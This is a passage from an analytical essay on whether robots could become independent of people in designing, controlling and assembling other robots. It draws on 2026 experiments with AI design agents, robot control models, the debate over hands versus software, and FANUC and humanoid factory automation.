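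*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger physical test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave four AI agents a stock of about 3,000 toy-like parts of 132 types, including plastic bricks, gears, wheels and motors. The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. They had to design robots to cross ten obstacles, including a wall, a gap, a narrow bridge and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. The agents also wrote the motor program, a timed list of speeds with no sensor feedback.

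The number of possible robots is enormous. If each new part can be any of 132 types, in any of ten places and four orientations, there are 5,280 options for every part. For 25 parts, this gives

5,280²⁵/25! ≈ 10⁶⁸

assemblies, where dividing by 25! avoids counting the same parts in a different order. Successful robots had a median of 114 parts.

Each agent could run 30 simulations per task. If it failed, it got 30 more and could add a 3D-printed part of its own design. The agents passed 98% of the easiest tasks in simulation, 70% of the middle ones and 48% of the hardest. Random and evolutionary search passed none with 30 simulations, and with 300 they passed only three of 20 runs on the easiest tasks, though Lipson and Pollack's work used 100,000. The agents did much better because they often started with a workable idea. The agents also needed the simulator, since the best model passed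 only two of the 30 tasks when it had to produce a design in a single attempt.

### Why simulated robots fail in the real world

Nehme and colleagues first built 15 robots that had passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts. None of them crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of contact.

Some failures come from wrong numbers in the simulator. Opus 5.5, which was assigned to improve the simulator, asked for measurements of the actual parts, and the researchers made them. They found that the pins holding many of the joints resist a twist of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, less than a fifth of the assumed value. Other failures come from physics that the simulator leaves out. The original simulator did not model bricks peeling apart or the battery's voltage dropping under load. Chen and colleagues could not build some of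 their successful designs because the simulated tendons passed through other parts of the body and the motors had more power for their size than almost any real motor.

Searching through many designs makes these errors worse. If the simulator has too much friction, the designs that benefit most from the extra friction rank highest. Lipson and Pollack's robots fit this pattern. The robot with the shortest predicted distance performed as predicted, while the one with the longest covered barely a quarter of its predicted distance. With only three robots, though, this may be a coincidence.

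Two robots with the same design also differ slightly, because a person may press a gear on too tightly or build one side a little out of line. To allow for some of this, Nehme and colleagues required each design to pass in simulation from three starts: the normal one, one a millimetre to the side and one 50 milliseconds late. They define the gap between simulation and reality as the probability that a design fails in the real world after passing in simulation, which was 100% at first.

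Opus 5.5 then adjusted the simulator until it matched measurements and videos of real runs. For the main test, the researchers built every design that passed in the adjusted simulator. A robot succeeded if it crossed the course within three tries.

| Difficulty | Tasks for the four agents | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 40 | 39 | 30 |
| Middle | 40 | 28 | 19 |
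| Hardest | 40 | 19 | 8 |

Overall, 57 of the 86 robots worked in reality, so the failure rate fell to 34%. But on the hardest level, only 8 of the 40 tasks led to a robot that worked in reality.

The agents then received videos of the failures at the two easier levels. One video showed a robot from Opus 5.5 spinning its spoked wheels against a bump. The agent reduced the friction in its copy of the simulator until the design failed there too, then replaced the wheels with slowly turning, leg-like ones, and the new robot crossed. One round of repairs raised the share of designs that worked at these levels from 73% to 93%. The researchers retested each robot on the course where the agents had seen it fail, so the result shows that the agents can repair a design, but not that their next design for a new course would be better.

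Commercial robots also have to do many things with one body, and the agents found such robots much harder to design. When they had to design a single robot for all ten of the easiest obstacles, the best robot crossed six. The bumps require high ground clearance, the bridge requires a narrow body, and the rope requires a light body that can hang. None of the robots combined all the features they needed.

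### Mechanisms and electronics

The robots in these experiments were mostly assembled from finished components. A general robot designer would also have to design the components, starting with mechanisms such as gearboxes and clamps. Engineers draw these in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which language models can operate by writing code.

This ability developed quickly in 2026. In April, *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models* (Adler, Russo and Cafarella, 2026) presented a prototype that could build complex assemblies with moving parts. It reported that no existing system of this kind could do so, even for a pair of scissors. By October, *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had tested four leading models on 46 types of mechanism, including transmissions, alarm clocks and coin sorters, with one attempt of up to three hours per model at each type. Between them,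 the models solved 34 in simulation, but the strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 most complex.

GPT-6 Astra solved eight tasks when it had simulation tools but chose its own tests, and 22 when it received detailed results from physical tests designed for its particular mechanism. All four models did worst on mechanisms that depend on contact, such as locking, sliding and releasing. Contact also caused many of the failures in the brick robots. Zhang and colleagues allowed a simplified gear model that leaves out individual teeth, so a transmission could pass without proof that its teeth would stay engaged. The researchers show one printed prototype, a hand-operated device for lifting a cup.

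The evidence on electronics is more mixed. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested models on designing 300 circuit boards from a description of what each should do and the datasheets of its components. Software checked the connections and then simulated the circuit. The best model had an overall pass rate of 8.15%. The paper was published in March and tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than those that designed the brick robots, so current models may do better.

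Models are much better at reading a circuit board design than at producing one. In *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly answered 93% of questions about existing boards. An agent with that ability could help an engineer check a board, but might not be able to design one.

Robot designers can buy chips, but a population of robots with full closure would have to make its own. Part of chip design is layout, in which engineers turn a circuit diagram into the shapes that a factory will print on silicon. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on layout in 22 set-ups. The best average score was 80 out of 100 on public tasks and 67 on private ones, and the worst were below 5 on both. The models started with a finished circuit, and software checked their work. The scores measure layout quality, so they are not comparable with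 the pass rate for circuit boards.

### Prototypes and life tests

These results partly support the idea that robots will stop needing people for design first. AI agents can already produce and revise simple designs for little money, and they have improved within months. If design meant only drawings and code, AI might well take it over before robots could assemble or repair one another.

But a design must be built and tested before anyone can be sure it works. Nehme and colleagues spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing 135 small robots by hand, or nearly two hours per robot. This work also made the agents' designs much better, because the agents learned from the measurements and videos. The researchers suggest that robots could one day build and test the designs. Until then, AI systems will need people to make prototypes, so robot design cannot become fully independent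 of people before assembly does, at least for new kinds of robot.

Better simulators would reduce the number of prototypes needed, but simulators are least reliable for designs and materials that nobody has tried. They also need to predict wear. The brick robots had to work for only a few seconds, but Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW, and its forearm was the weakest part.

Tests of a robot's lifespan take a long time, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a company wants to be 90% confident that its robot's mean time between failures, the average operating time before it breaks down, is at least 10,000 hours. If breakdowns happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of running for a total of T hours without one is

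e^(−T/M),

where M is the mean time between failures. The chance falls to 10% when T is about 2.3 times M, so the prototypes would have to run for 23,000 hours without a breakdown. One robot would need more than two and a half years. A hundred robots could do it in under ten days, but this shortcut doesn't work for parts that wear out. If every gearbox failed after 5,000 hours, all hundred robots would still pass. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but they need data from real parts to work out what the results mean for normal use.

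The production process also needs testing, but it has received little attention in research on AI design. The median brick robot had 2.6 times as many pieces as the successful design with the fewest pieces for the same task. About 20 of its parts had to go into places that earlier parts already blocked. Nehme and colleagues had not asked the agents to make assembly easy, so these results don't prove that the agents couldn't do so. Figure's engineers, by contrast, redesigned their robot to reduce the number of parts and the time needed to make them.

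Robots could avoid much of this work by copying a model that people had already designed and tested. Like von Neumann's machine, they would only need to follow the instructions and pass them on. But they would have to do new design work whenever they replaced a part from a human factory with one they could make themselves. In the lunar plan, for example, poor local alloys make the second generation of machines much heavier. If a robot's arm became heavier for this reason, its motors, gearboxes and control software would probably have to change too, and the new arm would need its own prototypes and life tests.

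## Is skilled manual work limited by robot control or robot hardware?

Somebody also has to assemble those prototypes and repair them when they break, which takes manual skill. Robots are still bad at most such work, and experts disagree about why. Some blame control, meaning the software that decides how the robot moves, while others blame the hardware, especially the hands. The answer affects how quickly robots could take over the work, because a company can copy better software to all its robots at once, but would have to design and build better hands and fit them on each one.

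Control seems to be the main limit for the simple tasks that researchers have tested. There is much less evidence about work that people do largely by touch, where hardware may well be limiting robots.

### From camera image to movement

Many of the leading robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in a written instruction as well as camera images. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. Most of the network started out as a general model for interpreting images and text. The engineers added a smaller network, the "action expert", to produce the movements. The robot then works as follows:

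1. A person gives it a task, such as cleaning the kitchen. A planning model splits the task into short steps, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator can draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later if the step goes well. It draws a new picture at least every four seconds.
3. π0.7 receives the step and the picture, along with the current and recent views from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints.
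4. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them, in five rounds, into the next 50 commands for the joints. On most of the company's robots, this is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new set based on fresh images.

The random start is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. A gripper can approach a mug from the left or the right, but the average of the two paths might run straight into the mug. Starting from random numbers lets the model produce one path instead of averaging them.

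The model receives no touch signals, so it has to infer from the images and joint positions whether the robot has a firm grip on something.

### Learning from demonstrations and practice

Engineers usually start the training with recordings of people teleoperating robots. They adjust the model to maximise the average of

log π(a | o, C),

where a is the operator's next series of movements, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the instruction with any other context. π(a | o, C) is the probability that the model gives to those movements. The training therefore makes the model more likely to do what a person did in a similar situation.

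A robot trained by imitation rarely sees how to recover from its mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make the same ones. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, can teach it to recover. For *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence had robots practise a task while people stepped in to correct them. The training software estimated how much better or worse each action was than expected, and the model learned to tell good actions from bad ones. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work in a given time and failed about half as often.

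*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning produced a similar improvement, raising the average success rate on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Neither method requires new hands or sensors, so poor control must have caused many of the earlier failures.

Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on poor demonstrations and failed attempts. To make these useful, people had to score each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. When the robot works, the engineers ask it for quality 5, no mistakes and a faster time than in most of the recordings. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without these labels worse, while a model trained with them kept improving.

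Generalist's *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026, needs much less teleoperation. The company trained the base model on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices during all kinds of activities. The model then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist says teleoperators produce slow, awkward movements because they can't feel forces, see the work poorly and face delays.

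### What robots could do in 2026

Generalist reports an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1, compared with 64% for its previous model. These averages appear to cover only three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row without human help. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier systems took about 34. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it acknowledges that the model does not reach 99% on everything it has tried.

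Even 99% may be too low for assembly. If building a robot took 500 separate operations, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them without an error would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

The robots would have to notice and correct nearly all their mistakes, or be far more reliable at each operation.

Success rates also fall when the work is unfamiliar. According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60–80% of the time on tasks that are new to it or to the type of robot it is controlling. It could follow sequences of three to six instructions in six unfamiliar rooms (four kitchens and two bedrooms). But it could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, and needed a person to talk it through each step. After the engineers trained a planning model on that coaching, the robot did about as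 well without the coach.

Unfamiliar work lowered the success rate more for *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026), another new control model. In a simulated benchmark, it succeeded at 80.8% of simple tasks it had trained on, 60.0% of familiar tasks with several parts, and 30.6% of unfamiliar tasks with several parts.

The models are hard to rank because most research groups test their own model on tasks they chose themselves. Several groups use π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, for comparison. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested π0.5 on a range of tasks with real robots, including placing shoes on a rack (90% success) and plugging in a network cable (20%). *LM-X* (2026) tested it on seven tasks, including precise insertion, with 20 trials of each.

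| Real-robot test | Success rate of π0.5 | Success rate of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboChallenge* | 43.7% | None tested |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| *World Dreamer v5-lite* | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| *LM-X* | 36.4% | 73.5% |

The same older model scored from 36% to 65%, so a new model's score depends heavily on the tasks as well as the model. The number of trials is also small. If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 53% to 89%.

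*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. The best results came from simple, repetitive jobs. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items in a warehouse, works at close to human speed, though it sometimes needs human help.

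Assembly was much less advanced. One system inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that humanoid robots could plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to assemble a simple IKEA shelf by placing the planks, but could handle only one kind of plank, and a person drove all the screws.

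The review dates from February, and some of it is already out of date. It described Figure's package-sorting robots as about four times slower than a worker, but the robots in the company's May livestream kept up a roughly human pace.

### The case that control is the limit

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their "brains" are probably a bigger problem than their bodies, and compares humanoids with self-driving cars. The comparison supports her view only if robot bodies are already good enough. Human drivers had shown that cars could handle city traffic long before software could drive them, but nobody has shown as clearly that a humanoid's hands can do a mechanic's work.

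Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that remotely controlled machines and industrial arms have lacked only a competent controller, and that an AI that could do every kind of remote work would be one. He points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance.

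The history shows that machines can do skilled physical work under human control. It is weaker evidence of how quickly or cheaply they can do it, because people used remote manipulators mainly where nobody could safely or easily go. Binder's explanation is that a remotely controlled machine still needs an operator, so it saves no labour and makes sense only when the operator can't be there in person. An AI controller would remove the cost of the operator, which could make such machines worth building for ordinary work.

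Binder also cites amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that an intelligent user can do a lot with a crude hand. But a robot with a similar hook would be at a disadvantage, because the amputee can feel the pull of the cable through the harness and often has a natural hand to help.

Recent robots have done delicate work with very simple hands. The arms that Ai and colleagues used all have parallel-jaw grippers, whose two fingers can only move together and apart. With these grippers, π0.7 made espresso, peeled vegetables and turned a shirt inside out. Another Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key, which the roboticist Benjie Holson had called extremely hard without force sensing. But it took about five times as long as a person, and Rivière and Denain suspect that the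 company had trained it on that lock.

### The case that hardware is the limit

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that companies are trying to teach robots manual skill without touch, the sense it depends on most. Rodney Brooks has developed robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He also has a commercial interest in the debate, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids.

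A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Different nerve endings detect different things:

- Merkel cell complexes respond to gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture.
- Meissner corpuscles pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.
- Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect other vibrations.
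- Ruffini endings register how far the skin is stretching.

Human muscles and tendons have their own sensors for length and force. The Figure 03 robot has a touch sensor in each fingertip and a camera in each palm. That is far fewer sensors than a person has, but the difference doesn't show how many a given job needs. A palm camera can also give a robot information that a human hand doesn't provide.

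A better guide is what happens when people lose their sense of touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need a much better sense of touch than anyone has built. But the woman did eventually light the match, so this task was possible without feeling in the fingertips, although she could still feel with the rest of her fingers and her muscles.

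The mechanics of the hand are another weak point. The most common robot hands are still parallel-jaw grippers, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks, none has been strong, robust and durable enough for industrial work.

Brooks's main argument is that robots lack training data on touch. AI systems learned to recognise speech and label images from recordings, which engineers had spent decades learning to make in a form people could still understand. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Video of a person tightening a screw shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press or when the screw starts to bind. Teleoperated demonstrations have a similar gap, because most operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches.

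Part of this argument is about control, because the missing data limits what the software can learn. But engineers can't collect the data without better sensors. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has begun to address this with a glove that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels the forces on the robot's joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact.

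Some later results count against Brooks. Holson, who works with him, estimated from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Turning a key or inserting a connector requires much greater accuracy, and robots can now do both, at least with objects they have trained on. Brooks also expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. If CATL's claims are accurate and its robots pay for themselves, he was much too pessimistic. But neither example shows that a robot can carry out an unfamiliar repair by touch.

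Lee agrees with Brooks about hands and adds that humanoids use too much energy and wear out too soon. Better software may waste less energy, but it can't increase a battery's capacity. These problems mostly limit how long a robot can work and what it costs, rather than its skill. An arm bolted to a factory floor can run on mains power, and Atlas already changes its own batteries.

### Putting a person at the controls

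A skilled person can test whether control or hardware is the limit by teleoperating a robot through a task that its software can't do. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough for that task and the limit is the software. If the person also fails, better control alone may not help.

A teleoperator's failure is harder to interpret than a success, however, because it may result from a poor view, delays or a lack of touch. Software that runs on or near the robot avoids some of these problems. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, so a human operator's performance is not always the best the hardware can do.

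For the simplest work, the test points clearly to control as the limit. Arkhangelskiy developed PhAIL, a benchmark that compares control models with a person teleoperating the same robot. *Introducing PhAIL* describes the task, in which an arm with a two-finger gripper moves items one by one from one bin to another. Each model gets hundreds of runs, and the staff who load the bins don't know which model is running. The best model took about seven times as long per operation as the teleoperator. In results presented at *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a person had to help about every four minutes. The arm and gripper could clearly work much faster. But the April results covered only four open-source models, and the best commercial systems may be closer to human speed.

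Ai and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people and π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. They recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. The model hadn't been trained on any laundry data from the arms either. Each person got three attempts and no warm-up.

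The people succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. (The paper counts 30 human attempts, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%.) On average, the people completed slightly more of the task, 90.9% compared with 85.6%. The software had therefore roughly caught up with expert operators on their first attempts at this task. The remaining failures could be due to the hardware, because these arms are hard to control precisely, or to lack of practice. The researchers could have found out by letting the operators practise. If the operators had gone on to fold nearly every shirt, that would have shown the arms were good enough.

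Neither test involved much work by touch. A more useful test for robots that have to maintain each other would have expert teleoperators use one Figure 03 to replace a motor in another's forearm. If the operators could do it in a reasonable time, Cotra and Binder would have strong evidence that better control is enough. If they kept dropping screws and damaging cables even after weeks of practice, Brooks and Lee would have the better case.

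### Making the work easier for robots

Even if robot hands stay crude, engineers can change the work to suit them. Binder argues that production demands so much dexterity only because people designed it for human hands. A robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill and pull its trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Lee largely agrees. He says cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, although people might have to redesign the world's machines with "bigger knobs".

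Warehouses have already made such changes. Brooks says that the soft packages for home deliveries and the suction cups that pick them up developed together, and that suction is now the fastest and easiest way to grab them. Vulcan works in an area without people and barely has to move around. The Berkeley robot similarly needed special handles on the last plank of its shelf.

Redesign would suit robots that build robots particularly well, because engineers could change the product as well as the tools. They could replace tiny screws with clips, put connectors where a gripper can reach them, and make a whole forearm removable so that a robot never has to work inside it. But somebody would still have to repair the forearm or make a new one, and clips and larger connectors could add weight to an already cramped part of the robot.

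Everything else that robots would have to maintain is much harder to adapt. Power stations, mines and chip factories are full of equipment built for human hands, and much of it will stay in use for decades. If everyone died suddenly, as in Cotra's scenario, the robots could fit bigger knobs later, but they would need to keep the power on in the meantime.

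## How much of a robot is assembled by robots?

Factories can avoid some of the problems of robot hands by designing the product, the tools and the whole line for the robots that will do the work. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has done this for over 40 years, and robots now do much of the work of building its new robots. Humanoids are far behind in building other humanoids. As of late 2026, the best-documented case was a factory in China where they carried and stacked materials alongside human staff.

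### FANUC's robot factories

In September 1980, FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment there in the first year, with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary machine factory needed for the same output.

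These were plans, and robots did not take over every kind of work at once. More than two years later, it was still news that FANUC used many robots to assemble motors in a new factory (Hartley, 1983, *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*).

Robots had an easier start in machining, the cutting of metal into precise parts, because the machine tool does the skilled work and the robot only has to load and unload it. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has made robot parts since 2018. It has 13 groups of equipment, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. A part goes through the following steps:

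1. A robot with a magnet or suction cup picks a piece of raw metal out of a disordered pile.
2. Another robot finds the piece with a camera, grips it and loads it into a machine tool. If the camera misses it, the system tries again instead of stopping.
3. After the cutting, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges.
4. A measuring machine, which also loads automatically, checks the dimensions.
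5. A conveyor takes the part to the robot factory next door.

FANUC still finds it difficult to automate visual inspection and the inspection of screws.

FANUC reports different levels of automation for different products. In its corporate profile, FANUC (2026) says that robots do every step of assembling servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive the motors, from fitting circuit boards and fans into the case to testing the result. For the motors, it claims only "a high level of automation". It says that many robots work in the systems that assemble new robots, and that the new robots then move automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before shipment. For some of FANUC's machine tools and moulding machines, workers assemble the heavy parts with help from collaborative robots, which are arms that can safely share a space with people.

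FANUC claims that robots do every step of assembling its amplifiers, but it doesn't claim this for its robots, so people may still do some of that work. Robotic assembly lines can also need regular human help. FANUC's *Mibu Electronics Factory* (2023) describes a line where two collaborative robots and four robot modules assemble display units, while workers supply the parts and remove the finished units.

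It is hard to tell how many people remain. The whole FANUC group had 10,113 employees in March 2025, but that includes designers, sales staff and repair technicians around the world, and the profile has no figures for individual factories. *More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) supports the company's general picture. It describes a tour of one of the 20 factories at FANUC's headquarters, which together had more than 2,700 robots. The visitors saw only one worker, who seemed to be carrying cleaning or lubricating equipment. But Anderson was a guest at a company open day and describes only one building.

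### What "lights-out" production means

Engineers call a factory "lights-out" if it can run without workers, and therefore without lighting. Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation* uses a strict definition, in which human hands never touch the product during manufacture. The machines can still stop for people to maintain them.

According to Assembly, FANUC's robot factory can run for up to 600 hours, or 25 days, without people assembling products or moving parts. People are there for routine maintenance and in case something goes wrong. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites an estimate of up to 30 days, with 50 robots built every 24 hours. That rate can't describe all of FANUC's production, because the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* put the company's output at around 8,000 robots a month, or more than 260 a day. The lower figure may refer to one line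 or to an earlier period.

FANUC took decades to get an automated factory to run for long periods without interruption. Its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* traces the history of a factory that makes cabinets for robot controllers, which opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation. The early line had frequent minor stoppages. In later buildings, engineers changed the layout, stored parts between machines to reduce waiting, and gave the robots cameras. When they renewed the first building in 2022, they used wireless devices to avoid trouble with cables and added equipment that cleans the tools automatically. They still aimed for "minimal staff" rather than none.

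Most other companies use the term for individual processes. At Fabco-Air, a maker of pneumatic parts in Florida, staff set up and test the cutting machines during the day, and the machines run unattended all night and all weekend. When a machine stopped at night, it used to dial an employee, who had to drive in. Now the operators check the machines on their phones and decide whether the problem is worth the trip.

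"Unattended" therefore refers to the time between human visits, and people prepare the machines before they leave. If everyone died suddenly, as in Cotra's scenario, FANUC's factory might keep building robots for 25 days, as long as its supplies and electricity lasted. After that, robots would have to do the maintenance too.

### The steps of building a humanoid

A humanoid takes more assembly than an industrial arm, which typically has about six joints and is bolted to the floor. China's Leju Robotics and its manufacturing partner, Dongfang Precision, divide humanoid assembly into 24 stages with 77 inspection steps, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China*. The table shows the main kinds of work. Manufacturers rarely say exactly who does what, so the entries for people are partly inferred.

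| Step | What machines do | What people probably still do |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators: fit the motor, reducer and sensors into a casing | Assemble motors at FANUC and grease gearboxes at Figure | Much of the assembly where volumes are low |
| Limbs and torso: join the actuators to the frame | Hold, turn and carry parts | Most of the fitting and fastening |
| Wiring: lead cables through the body and plug them in | Little so far | Nearly all of it |
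| Battery: test the cells, build the pack and install it | Scan and test the cells at Figure | Some of the pack assembly and installation |
| Calibration: correct the errors in each joint and camera | Measure the errors and calculate the corrections | Set up the equipment and deal with unusual errors |
| Testing: run the finished robot | Move the robot and record faults | Investigate failures and replace bad parts |

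Robots need calibration because no two are exactly alike. If a shoulder sensor is wrong by one degree, a hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm will be about 12 millimetres off its calculated position. At BMW, Figure 02 had to place parts to within five millimetres.

Testing is the easiest of these steps to automate, because a test program can make a robot squat, walk and lift. At UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, China, each robot is tested for about four hours, according to Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots*. Repairing a robot that fails is much harder to automate, since the fault may be deep inside a finished limb. At Figure, nearly one robot in five needs further work after its first full test.

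### Cables, connectors and tight fits

A rigid part stays where a machine puts it, so engineers can build a fixture that holds the part in a known position, and a robot can then repeat the same movement thousands of times. This doesn't work with cables, because even if a robot knows exactly where it is holding one, the loose end can hang in many different positions, depending on how stiff the cable is and how someone coiled it. Pulling on one section also moves the rest.

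The robot then has to plug the cable in. The plug must face the right way and line up with the socket to within a fraction of a millimetre. If it goes in at a slight angle, it can touch opposite sides of the socket and jam, and pushing harder only increases the friction. People wiggle the plug until they feel it slide, then push until it clicks. A robot has to do this with a poorer sense of touch, often while its gripper blocks the camera's view. Bearings and shafts also have to fit tightly, but they are rigid, so a fixture can do much of the aligning.

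Japan's public research agency NEDO funded two projects on the problem well before today's AI control models. *自動車生産ラインにおける柔軟物取り付け作業の自動化* describes how Tohoku University worked with the carmaker Suzuki on fitting wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that run through a car. Vision systems that worked in the laboratory were hard to use on the production line because the lighting kept changing and other objects hid the parts. The researchers set out to automate only some of the fitting. The other project, described in *FA機器組立ロボットシステムの研究開発*, dealt with cables inside factory control equipment. Its developers worked on 3D sensing and force control, and on automatic recovery because they expected the robot to make mistakes.

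The best recent results are for simpler jobs. The system that never failed with rigid connectors took 27 seconds per connector. CATL claims 99% reliability, but only for one job on one product, which is probably much easier than wiring a whole humanoid.

A rough calculation shows what a humanoid would require. Suppose it has 30 actuators with two plugs each, or 60 plugs in all. At 27 seconds per plug, the work would take 27 minutes, and three stations working side by side could keep up with a line that finishes a robot every ten minutes. Speed is therefore a manageable problem. But if each plug went in correctly 99% of the time, the chance of wiring a whole robot without a mistake would be

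0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

Nearly half the robots would have at least one bad connection. For 80% of robots to pass at the first attempt, as they do at Figure, each plug would have to be connected correctly about 99.6% of the time, even if nothing else went wrong. Stations could check each plug and try again, but a loose plug may pass a quick electrical check and come out later when the robot moves.

Engineers can also reduce the number of cables. Figure's redesigned wrist, for example, has no moving cables. Circuit boards that plug directly into each other would help too, because they are rigid.

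### Humanoid factories in 2026

Companies that make humanoid robots advertise their factories mainly by capacity, the number of robots a factory could make in a year. Actual production can be far lower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that RoboFab, the factory of the American company Agility Robotics, makes about 150 to 500 humanoids a year, compared with its target of 10,000.

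| Factory | Output | Staff | Known automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFab (Agility, United States) | About 150–500 a year; target of 10,000 | 500 planned | Probably little |
| BotQ (Figure, United States) | Over 150 workstations | Unknown | Machines grease gearboxes and test battery cells |
| Liuzhou (UBTECH, China) | Planned capacity of over 10,000 a year | Unknown | Robots carry materials, and robot arms help with assembly |
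| Leju and Dongfang Precision (China) | Claimed capacity of about 10,000 a year | Unknown | Line can switch models without a full shutdown |

RoboFab is the only one of the four with a known staffing plan, so the labour in each robot can be estimated. If 500 people each work 1,800 hours a year and make 10,000 robots, every robot takes 90 hours of human work. Denain and Rivière assume that the factory would reach about 60% of its target, which raises the figure to 150 hours. Both figures cover everyone on site, including managers, but leave out work at the suppliers.

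Larger factories should need much less labour per robot. Denain and Rivière estimate, mainly from experience with battery and car factories, that plants making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. At 1,800 hours a year, that is about 7 to 22 hours per robot. They assume ordinary factories with human workers, so the saving would not depend on using humanoids on the assembly line.

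UBTECH's factory started production on 12 September 2026. It covers 14,000 square metres and completes a robot every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Each robot can take longer than ten minutes to build because, as MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out, many robots can be at different stages of assembly at once. With four hours of tests per robot, about 24 would have to be in testing at any time to keep up that pace.

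The claimed speeds are also a poor guide to annual output. At one robot every ten minutes, the Liuzhou line would need fewer than 1,700 hours to make 10,000, which is less than one eight-hour shift per working day. Leju's line makes one every 30 minutes but has the same claimed capacity, because it would run for about 5,000 hours. UBTECH may also not find enough buyers. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of what the new factory could make in a year.

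### Humanoids that help to build humanoids

Several companies, including Figure and Apptronik with its manufacturing partner Jabil, have said their humanoids would help make more humanoids. UBTECH has given the most detail about what its robots do on the production line. Gasgoo says two UBTECH models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, work with human operators to unstack and stack goods, load equipment and transport materials. The line also has collaborative arms, other handling machines, transport vehicles and rotating workbenches that let the assembler reach every side of a robot.

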